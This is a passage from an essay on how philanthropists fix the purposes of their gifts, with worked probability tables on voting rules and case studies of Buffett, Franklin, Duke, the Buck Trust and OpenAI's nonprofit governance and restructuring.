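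Buffett's explanation of the unanimity rule in his November 2024 letter was mostly practical. The rule would protect his children from pressure by giving each of them an answer for anyone who asked for money. Entrepreneur's *'Father Time Always Wins'* quotes that answer: "It's not something that would ever receive my brother's consent." Buffett also linked the rule to his friends' curiosity about how much confidence he had in his children, which suggests that he saw it as a safeguard too.

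In the same letter he said that he had chosen three possible successors in case any of the children died or could no longer serve. He didn't name them publicly. A year later he added that the successors were not ranked and that none was tied to a particular child.

Buffett gave several reasons for leaving the use of the money open. In 2023 he wrote that laws about philanthropy would change, and that "wise trustees above ground are preferable to any strictures written by someone long gone" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He gave more reasons in his letter of November 2025, which *Warren Buffett is 'going quiet' after he steps down* (Lake, 2025) reproduces in full. He had considered various grand philanthropic plans early on and found that they weren't feasible. His children, unlike him, could respond to new tax policies and a changing world. "Ruling from the grave does not have a great record,"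 he wrote, and he had never felt an urge to do it.

Buffett also told his children not to fear failure, and said they needed only to do somewhat better than government and other philanthropists generally do. This is a low standard for such a large fortune, but it may reduce the timidity that worried Rosenwald, since trustees who expect blame for every failed grant have good reason to make safe ones.

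The 2025 letter also shows why Buffett hurried. His children were already 72, 70 and 67, and he wanted them to distribute nearly everything before their successors had to take over. He trusted his children, but he could not assume that the successors would choose as he hoped.

### A deadline for the transfer only

In July 2026 Buffett replaced the ten-year period with a fixed date. He wrote in a Berkshire Hathaway release that he hoped his children could dispose of all his shares by 31 December 2034, and that the shares would go to four family foundations "one way or the other" by then. Susie will be 81 by that date. She runs one of the foundations and chairs the largest, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation. Her brothers each run one of the other two. Buffett still held shares worth roughly $160 billion when he died.

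Hanson points out that the new deadline applies to transferring the shares, not to spending the money. Rosenwald's trustees had to spend everything, whereas the Buffett foundations could in principle put the money into endowments. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out only about 5 per cent of its assets a year, and good investments can earn that much. The Giving Pledge letter shows that Buffett once wanted the money spent quickly, but a public statement like that probably doesn't bind the foundations.

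It's also unclear how much the unanimity rule still covers. Sorace (2026), in *Where Warren Buffett's $157B fortune goes next*, reports that the shares will go into a trust that the children must empty by the end of 2034, with unanimous votes. Lichtenberg notes that one can't tell from the July statement whether the shares would pass through the trust or go straight to the foundations. Even if they pass through the trust, the children may have to agree only on how much each foundation gets. Each foundation's board can then make its own grants unless it has adopted a similar rule.

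The division could still matter a great deal. The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which has supported reproductive health care, received three-quarters of the shares Buffett gave in July 2026 but only two-fifths of those he gave in November. On $160 billion, the difference between those proportions is $56 billion.

Buffett also kept some control during his life by giving in instalments. *Warren Buffett stunned by Epstein pull as he snubs Gates Foundation* (Funk, 2026) reports that Buffett donated about $48 billion to the Gates Foundation over two decades, then left it out of his gifts in July 2026 after disclosures about Bill Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He could stop giving without proving that anyone had broken the terms of a gift. A founder who hands over the whole endowment at once gives up that power, and one who gives in instalments keeps it only until death.

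### What a unanimity rule does to the chance of agreement

Suppose each of three trustees favours a proposed change with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all three favour it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Under majority rule, the change also passes when exactly one trustee objects. That can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, which adds about 0.44 and brings the total to about 0.78. The change would therefore usually fail if the vote had to be unanimous but usually pass under majority rule.

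The difference grows quickly with the size of the board:

| Trustees | All must agree | Two-thirds must agree | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 27 | 0.00007 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Carnegie's research institution began with 27 trustees, and its deed required two-thirds of them to agree to a change. If each trustee independently had a 70% chance of supporting a change, it would pass nearly three times in four under that rule, but only about once in 15,000 attempts if the vote had to be unanimous. Buffett's unanimity rule is workable partly because he applied it to only three people.

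Unanimity is much better than majority rule at stopping bad proposals. If each of three trustees independently had a 0.3 probability of favouring a mistake, a majority would approve it about 22 per cent of the time, but all three would do so less than 3 per cent of the time. The choice of rule should therefore depend on whether the founder is more afraid of a harmful change or of no change.

It also depends on what happens when a vote fails. A failed vote to amend a purpose leaves the old one in place, but a failed vote on grants leaves the money unspent, which under Rosenwald's letter would eventually have broken the terms of the gift. A deadline pushes trustees to compromise, but it may also favour the most stubborn one, who can hold out until the others give in. Buffett's statement of July 2026 reduces this danger by naming the foundations that will receive the shares in any case, but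 it doesn't settle how much each will get.

The assumption that trustees decide independently is unrealistic, particularly for siblings. They grew up in the same house, they talk to one another, and one may persuade the others, so their votes are more alike and unanimity is easier to reach. If they always agreed, every voting rule would produce the same result, and the proposal would pass with probability 0.7. If they reached a shared view half the time and decided independently the other half, unanimity would succeed about 52 per cent of the time. Shared views also weaken the safeguard, because three people with the same mistaken belief provide little more protection than one.

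Trustees can also bargain. Howard might agree to a grant for early education, which Susie has long funded, if she agrees to one for food security, his main field. Such deals make agreement more likely without making either grant better. The figure of 0.7 isn't fixed either, because a trustee who knows that two others can block a bad idea may examine it less carefully.

If a successor replaces one of Buffett's children, the three people voting may have less in common, so they may agree less often but notice more of each other's mistakes.

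## Franklin, Duke and Buck: purposes fixed in detail

Benjamin Franklin, the tobacco and electricity magnate James B. Duke and the California widow Beryl Buck left much more detailed instructions than Rosenwald or Buffett. Franklin specified how his trustees should use the money, Duke specified who should receive it and in what shares, and Buck specified where it had to be spent. Franklin's method stopped working within a few decades. Duke's list of recipients has lasted a century, although courts had to loosen his rules on investment. Buck's restriction survived a lawsuit after her gift turned out to be worth more than 20 times what the tax authorities had thought.

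### Franklin's loans to young craftsmen

In June 1789, ten months before he died, Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Two friends had lent him money when he started out as a printer (Billy Penn, 2023), and he wanted to help other young men in the same way.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts quotes the terms in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). Each city was to lend the money at 5 per cent a year to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. Each loan was to be between £15 and £60, and two respectable citizens had to vouch for the borrower's character and guarantee repayment. In Boston, the selectmen, who governed the town, were to manage the loans with the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Franklin expected them to work unpaid.

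He also expected the loans to make the fund grow. Money lent at 5 per cent grows by a factor of 1.05 each year if the managers lend out all the interest again, so after a century each city would have:

£1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ £131,500

Franklin rounded this to £131,000. Each city was to spend £100,000 of it on public works and keep lending the other £31,000 for a second century. Multiplying £31,000 by 131 gives £4,061,000, the final sum in the codicil. Of that, £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to the state. Franklin did not presume "to carry my Views farther".

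The calculation assumes that all the money is always on loan, every borrower repays, and the scheme costs nothing to run. Small shortfalls matter a great deal over a century. At 4 per cent, £1,000 would have grown to only about £50,500.

### What the two cities ended up with

The results look like this, with Franklin's forecasts converted at the rate his executors used, $4,444.44 for £1,000:

| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
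|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | about $100,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

Boston's first figure, for July 1891, comes from Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*. The other three come from Schwartz's *Ben Franklin’s Gift that Keeps on Giving* (2009). Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995) puts the combined value in 1991 at $6.5 million, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast.

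*Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives only about $520,000 for Philadelphia, probably because it counts only the city's own share. Franklin's proportions gave the city about 26 per cent of the final $2 million, or about $520,000, and the state the rest.

In the first century Boston's fund grew by about 4.6 per cent a year and Philadelphia's by about 3.2 per cent. Two reports from the 1830s, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, help explain the difference. Philadelphia had kept lending but had often failed to collect. At the start of 1837 the fund had 112 borrowers. Nineteen had never paid any principal or interest, and some of those accounts were 34 years old. The city had waited so long that 58 of the debts might no longer be enforceable in court. The fund was worth $23,627 on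 paper, but a city council committee saw no hope of recovering all of it. With full compounding, the fund would have been worth nearly $40,000.

Boston's fund was hardly larger, at about $24,300, but the managers had put almost all of it on deposit with a life insurance company, where it earned about 5⅓ per cent. Only about $1,400 was on loan to craftsmen. The treasurer, William Minot, admitted that nobody had taken much care over the fund's growth until about 20 years earlier. From 1836 to 1891 it grew by roughly 5 per cent a year, the rate Franklin had wanted. Boston came closer to his forecast mainly because its managers had largely stopped lending to craftsmen, as he had intended the fund to do.

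According to Schwartz, officials diverted large sums from Franklin's bequests to cover public debt in Philadelphia and to pay for favourite building projects in Boston. Franklin had assumed there would always be "virtuous and benevolent Citizens" to look after the money.

### The end of apprenticeship

For the first few years, craftsmen borrowed almost all of Boston's fund. By 1836 they had less than 6 per cent of it, and by 1866 less than 1 per cent. The managers made their last loan to a craftsman in 1886. Factories were replacing workshops, so fewer young men served apprenticeships or planned to set up on their own. The managers relaxed the rules so that anyone who was "simply a mechanic" could borrow, but demand still disappeared.

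Franklin's requirement for guarantors caused a separate problem. Between 1811 and 1836 Boston made 91 loans, and the guarantors had to repay at least 50 of them in whole or in part. People became less willing to guarantee a young man's debt, and this might have happened even if apprenticeship had survived.

Franklin's choice of managers also became outdated. Boston stopped having selectmen when it became a city in 1822, so its aldermen took over their role. In 1904 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts decided that the aldermen had never been entitled to it, and that only the three ministers were lawful managers. The court added the mayor and eight citizens, as it recalled in *City of Boston v. Curley* (1931).

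The money for public works was easier to adapt. Boston's managers decided in 1893 to use it for a trade school, which they saw as the natural successor to apprenticeship. Lawsuits delayed them for years, and they broadened the plan to a technical institute, which opened in 1908. Andrew Carnegie, who admired Franklin, matched the fund's contribution with about $408,000. In Philadelphia, most of the money for public works went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science and technical education.

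In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end Boston's trust early and give the remaining money, about $1.6 million, to the technical institute. Supporters argued that the loans were the trust's only purpose and could no longer be made. The court disagreed in 1960, holding that Franklin had also wanted to make gifts to later generations after 100 and 200 years, and that the managers could still make the second gift. It suggested that they could probably find another charitable use for the income in the meantime. The managers later lent money to medical students.

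The trust expired in 1991, and two years later the court awarded nearly $5 million to the city and the state. According to a note added to Nealon (1993), the legislature then passed a law giving the money to the technical institute after all. In Philadelphia, the Franklin Institute received $850,000 from the final distribution, according to its *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*.

Franklin's precision about the 200-year term helped, because without it Boston would very likely have spent everything long before 1991. But he was just as precise about the loans, whose terms depended on how young men learned a trade in 1789. He foresaw trouble and wrote that "expedients will be found" to overcome it, but he gave no one clear power to adopt them. The managers had to improvise, and the courts sometimes took decades to rule on whether they had been entitled to.

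### Duke's nine shares

James B. Duke made fortunes in tobacco and in electric power, which was generated mostly from rivers in North and South Carolina. On 11 December 1924 he signed The Duke Endowment's *Indenture of Trust* (1924), the deed that created a permanent charity for the two states. He put in securities worth $40 million, mainly shares in his Duke Power Company, and added about $67 million in his will the next year, according to NCpedia's *Duke Endowment*. His lawyer said the indenture had taken more than ten years to prepare.

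The trustees had to add 20 per cent of each year's income to the capital until these additions reached $40 million. They were to divide the rest as follows:

| Recipient | Share |
|---|---|
| Duke University | 32% |
| Nonprofit hospitals in the Carolinas | 32% |
| Organisations for orphans in the Carolinas | 10% |
| Building rural Methodist churches in North Carolina | 6% |
| Davidson College | 5% |
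| Furman University | 5% |
| Johnson C. Smith University, a historically Black institution | 4% |
| Running rural Methodist churches in North Carolina | 4% |
| Retired Methodist preachers, and preachers' widows and orphans, in North Carolina | 2% |

Duke's will set different proportions for the money he added, most of which favoured hospitals. The indenture also set rules for spending within the shares. A rural church qualified only if it was in a place with no more than 1,500 people, and the trustees could pay at most half of what it needed. Hospitals would get up to a dollar a day for each bed that a poor patient occupied free of charge.

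Duke was unusually careful to separate his orders from his advice. He "suggests, but does not require" that most trustees come from the Carolinas. In a later section he explained why he had chosen each recipient and advised the university on what to teach. This separation avoided most of the trouble that Tilden's "I request" had caused.

He also urged the trustees to have the indenture read aloud at at least one meeting a year. He wrote that he could have helped more causes and places, but thought that "attempting too much" would do less good, and he wanted the trustees to stay within his limits. A yearly reading takes little effort and makes it hard for trustees to drift from the terms by forgetting them, though it can't stop trustees who know the terms and want to ignore them. It also works better when the document is precise. Trustees who have just heard that hospitals should get 32 per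 cent can check the accounts against that figure, which they couldn't do as definitely with a phrase like "advancement and diffusion of knowledge".

### The rule that had to change

Duke wanted the profits from electricity to benefit the communities that used it. He therefore let the trustees invest new money only in Duke Power, its subsidiaries or certain American government bonds. They could sell their Duke Power shares only if every trustee agreed, and he advised them not to sell without "the most urgent and extraordinary necessity".

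By 1963 more than 80 per cent of the endowment was in Duke Power stock, according to a law review note titled *Trusts*. The trustees asked for permission to invest more widely, but North Carolina's supreme court refused, saying they had to show more than a change in economic conditions.

Ten years later the same court agreed. Branch (1973), in *Davison v. Duke University*, explained that a 1969 federal tax law might force the endowment to reduce its stake in the company from 43 per cent to 25 per cent by 1979. Under Duke's rule, the trustees would have had to put the proceeds into government bonds, whose fixed payments lose value as prices rise. The average daily cost of caring for a hospital patient had risen from about $20 in 1960 to more than $55 in 1970. The endowment's investments lost nearly 16 per cent from 1967 to 1969, while the broader stock market gained about 27 per cent. The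 court let the trustees invest in other securities, and let them spend capital if the new law required it.

Selling the existing shares still needed a unanimous vote of up to 15 trustees. If each trustee independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, all 15 would agree about once in 200 votes. *James B. Duke Wins and Loses* reports that opposition from Duke's daughter Doris, who was a trustee, and a recovery in utility shares during the 1980s delayed the board's plans to diversify until after she died in 1993.

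Later changes were smaller. A 2008 court order dealt with the trustees' pay, and a 2009 order let them spend capital when the recipients reasonably needed it, as long as they preserved the trust permanently.

### Why Duke's list lasted

The courts changed how the trustees invested but didn't change Duke's list of recipients. This makes the endowment the best case for a precise purpose clause among the American foundations considered so far. It lasted partly because most of the recipients could adapt. Duke University's share is fixed, but its board can spend the money on almost anything that helps the university, so it can open a department in a science that didn't exist in 1924 without asking a judge.

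The wording also let the trustees depart from the percentages. They could withhold income from any recipient except Duke University and give it to another recipient, save it for later, or, by a three-quarters vote, spend it on a similar charity in the Carolinas. They could withhold income from the university too if it was badly run or took on debts it couldn't cover. If a recipient ceased to exist, its money would go to the others. Each part of the trust was separate, so that a court could strike down one provision without affecting the rest.

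The share for orphans shows how much small choices of wording can matter. Duke's clause covers organisations, agencies and societies "for the benefit of" orphans, so an agency that finds families for them could qualify. It could not have qualified under the asylum gifts that Rosenwald criticised. The dollar a day for hospital beds was less adaptable, and by 1970 it would have covered less than 2 per cent of the cost of a patient's care. But Duke had let the trustees spend any money left over on building and equipping hospitals, so the fixed rate did not leave the money unusable.

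Flexibility explains part of the endowment's success, but the trustees could not move its work to another region or take up an unrelated cause. A list that lasts is also not necessarily the best use of the money, and a board free to choose might have found greater needs outside the Carolinas. But Duke wanted to help particular communities he knew well, not to meet the greatest needs in the world, and a founder with that aim gains less from letting trustees reconsider it.

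### Buck's gift to Marin County

Beryl Buck and her husband Leonard lived for decades in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and had no children. In her last will, signed in 1973, she left most of her estate to provide "care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, notes that she had made five wills since 1961 and that every one contained the Marin restriction.

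When Beryl Buck died in May 1975, her estate included 69,156 shares in the Belridge Oil Company, which owned rich oil reserves in southern California. The shares had been trading between $85 and $126, and the tax authorities eventually accepted a value of about $170 each, or $11.7 million in total. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the holding worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million.

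Buck had named the San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five counties, as the trustee to distribute the money. Marin was the second-richest county in the United States and had only about 227,000 people. The foundation was soon spending far more there than in the other four counties combined. With relatively few needy people to help, it paid for projects ranging from cultural programmes to a bicycle path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*.

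The foundation's own rules let its distribution committee change the purpose of a gift, but only unanimously. John Cook, the neighbour and lawyer who drafted most of the will, said he had never heard of this power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. In January 1984 the committee voted four to two, with one abstention, in favour of lifting the Marin restriction, and the majority then went to court.

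### The trial of 1986

The foundation asked the court to change the restriction under cy pres. It argued that spending all the money in Marin had become impracticable and inefficient, because the fund was so large and the neighbouring counties were so much poorer. It didn't claim that Marin had no needs left.

Its own records made this harder to argue. It had accepted the trust knowing the price Shell had paid. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, had written that good applications from Marin greatly exceeded the money available and would probably do so for at least five years. A consultant it hired that year concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

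Early in the trial, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. Newspapers treated this as fatal to the foundation's case, but Dale argues that its lawyers should have expected the ruling and could have appealed. He thinks the trial strategy did more harm. To show that spending in Marin was inefficient, the foundation had to call its own staff to criticise grants it had previously praised. The charities that received those grants were furious, and many joined the campaign to remove the foundation as trustee.

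In July 1986 the foundation dropped its petition and asked to resign. Some of its allies, represented by a public-interest law firm, continued without it, so the judge still had to rule. In August he refused to change the will and found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". Nobody appealed. The lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust, slightly more than the tax authorities had thought the shares were worth. According to its *Our History*, a new Marin Community Foundation took over the grants in January 1987.

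John Simon, a law professor at Yale, made the best argument for the losing side. He said that foundations usually match the area they cover to the money they have, and that the gift Buck thought she was making fitted that pattern. Because the sale to Shell produced what he called a "posthumous surprise", he thought the court should ask whether she would have wanted to share the unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours. But Cook said the Bucks had both thought the shares were worth far more than the market price, and had told him not to sell until the price rose. They probably didn't expect a twentyfold increase, but they did expect a large one, and she kept the restriction in every will. The judge's reading of her wishes was therefore reasonable, even if the money could have helped more people in poorer counties.

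### Research on ageing

Buck's will restricted where her trustees could spend the money, but it did not limit the benefits to Marin residents. After the trial the court looked for major projects in the county. In August 1987 Thompson held hearings on 21 proposals to judge which would do the most for "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*. That standard was more ambitious than anything in Buck's purpose clause.

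The trust later helped create a centre for research on ageing in Novato, Marin County, now called the Buck Institute for Research on Aging. A treatment its scientists discover could help people anywhere, although Marin gets the laboratory and the jobs. The centre fits the part of the will about other charitable purposes better than the part about caring for the needy. It also partly answered the foundation's complaint about waste, because research can use a great deal of money even where few people are poor.

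### Planning for a gift that may multiply

Buck's will would have caused little controversy if the shares had stayed near $170. Someone who funds alignment research with AI company stock may also be giving shares that could rise as sharply as Buck's did. A founder in that position should say in advance what happens if they do. A founder who wants the restriction to hold at any value can add a sentence saying so, even one as blunt as the "I really mean it!" that Dale suggests.

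A founder who wants the purpose to widen as the fund grows can set a threshold. Suppose Buck had reserved the first $2 million of income a year for Marin, adjusted for inflation, and let the trustees spend the rest anywhere in the Bay Area. At a return of 5 per cent, the $11.7 million estate would have produced $585,000 a year, all of it for Marin. The later fund of $450 million would have produced $22.5 million, so even if inflation had doubled the reserved amount to $4 million, $18.5 million could have gone to other counties. Without the inflation adjustment, the amount reserved for Marin would have shrunk in real terms, as Duke's dollar a day did.

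Percentages alone would not have solved Buck's problem. If she had left 80 per cent to Marin and 20 per cent to its neighbours, Marin's share would still have grown about twentyfold when Shell bought the shares. Duke could rely on percentages because he divided his money among many recipients across a much larger area.

The terms should also cover a fall in value, since shares can collapse, as Rosenwald's trustees found after 1929. A founder with several aims can rank them so that the trustees know which to protect if there isn't enough money for all.

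## OpenAI: a broad purpose and a board that could interpret it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Ten years later, the nonprofit controlled a company worth about $500 billion. Beryl Buck's oil shares also grew far more valuable than expected, but she had restricted the money to one county, so her trustees had to go to court when they wanted to spend it elsewhere. OpenAI's founders chose a much broader purpose, which let its directors change nearly everything about the organisation and still maintain that they were pursuing that purpose.

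### The certificate of 2015

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, so its purpose clause is in its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015. A copy accompanies the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity regulator. After standard language on charity and education, the certificate gives a narrower aim, "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that this technology "will benefit the public", and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It also states that OpenAI is not organised for "the private gain of any person".

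The clause doesn't mention safety, humanity or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Its one specific promise about method is to release technology openly, but the phrases "will seek to" and "when applicable" leave most of that decision to the directors. The wording on private gain is firmer, but it concerns the nonprofit's own purpose and doesn't clearly stop the nonprofit from owning a company that pays investors.

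Another article makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes. Under California's rule on old assets, a later amendment might not let the corporation spend money already donated on new purposes.

The bylaws allowed between one and seven directors and made them the corporation's only members. The people who interpreted the purpose could therefore also elect and remove directors and vote on amendments to the certificate, including changes to the wording of the purpose. A donor had a vote only while serving as a director, as Musk did at first.

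### Words that came and went

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation. It also restated its mission almost every year in its tax returns. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these main changes:

| Tax year | Added | Dropped |
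|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans openly | |
| 2018 | | Building AI with "a larger community"; sharing plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | | "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI | "digital intelligence"; "most likely" to benefit; "help the world build" |
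| 2022 | "safely" | |
| 2024 | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of humanity" | Nearly everything else, including safety and financial return |

The removal of "safely" attracted the most attention. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but according to Willison's comparison it first appeared in 2022, although every earlier version had mentioned safe AI in some form. The change in 2021 was arguably larger. OpenAI had previously described itself as helping the world build safe AI, but now said it would build the technology itself.

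These documents differ in legal force. The certificate binds the corporation, and the bylaws bind the people who run it. Willison points out that the mission statement in a tax return has some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity should keep its exemption. But a tax return can't amend a purpose clause, so dropping "safely" did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. The Charter began as a statement of OpenAI's own policy.

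Statements outside the certificate can still be evidence of a nonprofit's purpose. In 2016, OpenAI told the tax authorities that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A court could in principle have relied on that statement, as the court in the Queen of Angels case relied on a hospital's tax statements.

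The directors have presumably amended the certificate since 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The original clause also covered developing and distributing AI technology, but the words about AGI, humanity and safety are new.

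### A chain of means

The directors could defend nearly every later decision as a means to the same end. If AGI is to benefit everyone, it matters who builds it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the founders had decided that "someone other than Google" should build it. A lab that wants to influence AGI has to build frontier models. These cost more than donors will give, so the lab needs investors. Investors want returns and a nonprofit can't sell shares, so the lab needs a company. If the company's structure puts investors off, the directors must change it.

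OpenAI has made this argument itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes an open letter in which OpenAI said that building AGI would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described nearly ten years of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission".

Each step is plausible, but the four together are less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66 per cent confident in all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Because the directors took the steps years apart, they never had to defend the whole argument at once. The Carnegie Endowment's trustees had at least stated their whole argument in 1917, when they supported a war as a means to peace.

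The Charter does contain one limit. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The directors can use this promise to judge when building AGI would stop being a good means to OpenAI's purpose. However, OpenAI would presumably decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and companies are reluctant to conclude that about a competitor.

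The founders began worrying about money in 2017. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards setting up a for-profit arm, and Musk suggested that Tesla could fund OpenAI as its "cash cow". Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn only a capped return. It moved all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The first deal gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly.

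The nonprofit's directors still had legal control, and in November 2023 they tried to use it by firing Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors considered suing, and Altman was back within days. The directors could choose who ran the company, but by then any other plan depended on people and technology inside the company.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up even legal control of the business. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public aim, would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff to pursue charity in fields "such as health care, education, and science". The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of control, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the restructuring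 on 28 October, after both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the revised plan. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

The two states recorded their conditions separately, California's in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the foundation and needs its approval to change that mission.
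- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the applicable risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
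- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

The company must also report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

The attorneys general also secured commitments on the Charter. Delaware requires the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California requires it to publish them. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but noted that the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it isn't in the company's own certificate. The group thinks the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally.

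The critics judged the outcome far better than the first proposal but worse than the old structure, in which the mission took priority over profit in every decision. The company's directors may now weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year.

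California's agreement has two further limits. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. OpenAI also agreed that the foundation's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which doesn't commit it to keeping that mission permanently. The 21-day notice requirement covers changes to the company's mission but not the foundation's. The attorneys general keep their ordinary powers over charities, and Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, but a founder who wanted a purpose to last would have asked for stronger protections than these.

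### What the foundation exchanged

The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Before the restructuring, it reportedly held about 2 per cent, plus a right to all profits left after investors had reached their caps.

The cap on the original subsidiary was somewhat above $250 billion. Suppose it had stayed at exactly $250 billion, and let P be the total profit, in billions of dollars, that the company ever pays out. Leaving aside the small 2 per cent stake, the nonprofit would have received P − 250 under the old arrangement, or nothing if P was below 250. Under the new one it receives 0.26 × P. The two are equal when:

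P − 250 = 0.26 × P, so P = 250 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 338

The new arrangement pays the foundation more than the old one only if total profits are below about $338 billion. On total profits of $1 trillion, the foundation would get $260 billion, compared with $750 billion under the old arrangement. The real figures would differ, because later investments had their own caps, new shares will dilute the 26 per cent, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

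The exchange was sensible if the directors expected OpenAI to become an ordinary successful company. But the foundation gave up the most in the case where AGI makes OpenAI's owners immensely rich, and the founders had created OpenAI with that case in mind. The warrant will return some of what the foundation gave up. As the critics point out, it also gives the foundation a financial reason to favour speed when its safety committee decides whether to delay a model.

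### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming in effect a closed, for-profit business. He was no longer a director, so he couldn't sue as a fellow trustee under *Holt*. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), California's attorney general also refused his application for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. He had to rely on his position as a donor.

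In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case went on. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she ruled that the question should go to trial.

She explained in her ruling that a donor has to prove a sign of intent to create a trust, some property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. A gift creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general mission. Musk replied that he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

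Gonzalez Rogers rejected the idea that, to create a trust, a donor must ask for something beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. So a fairly broad purpose can bind a charity if the donor attached it to the gift. She also held that Musk could sue as a donor even though he gave through intermediaries.

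The evidence was mixed on what conditions Musk had attached to his donations. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment" to stay a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". But Musk had himself suggested tying OpenAI to Tesla, and OpenAI's application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer argued that the money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026).

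Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* contrasts Musk's claimed "founding agreement" with the gift agreements that donors normally use to bind a charity. A one-page gift agreement stating his two conditions would have settled much of the argument.

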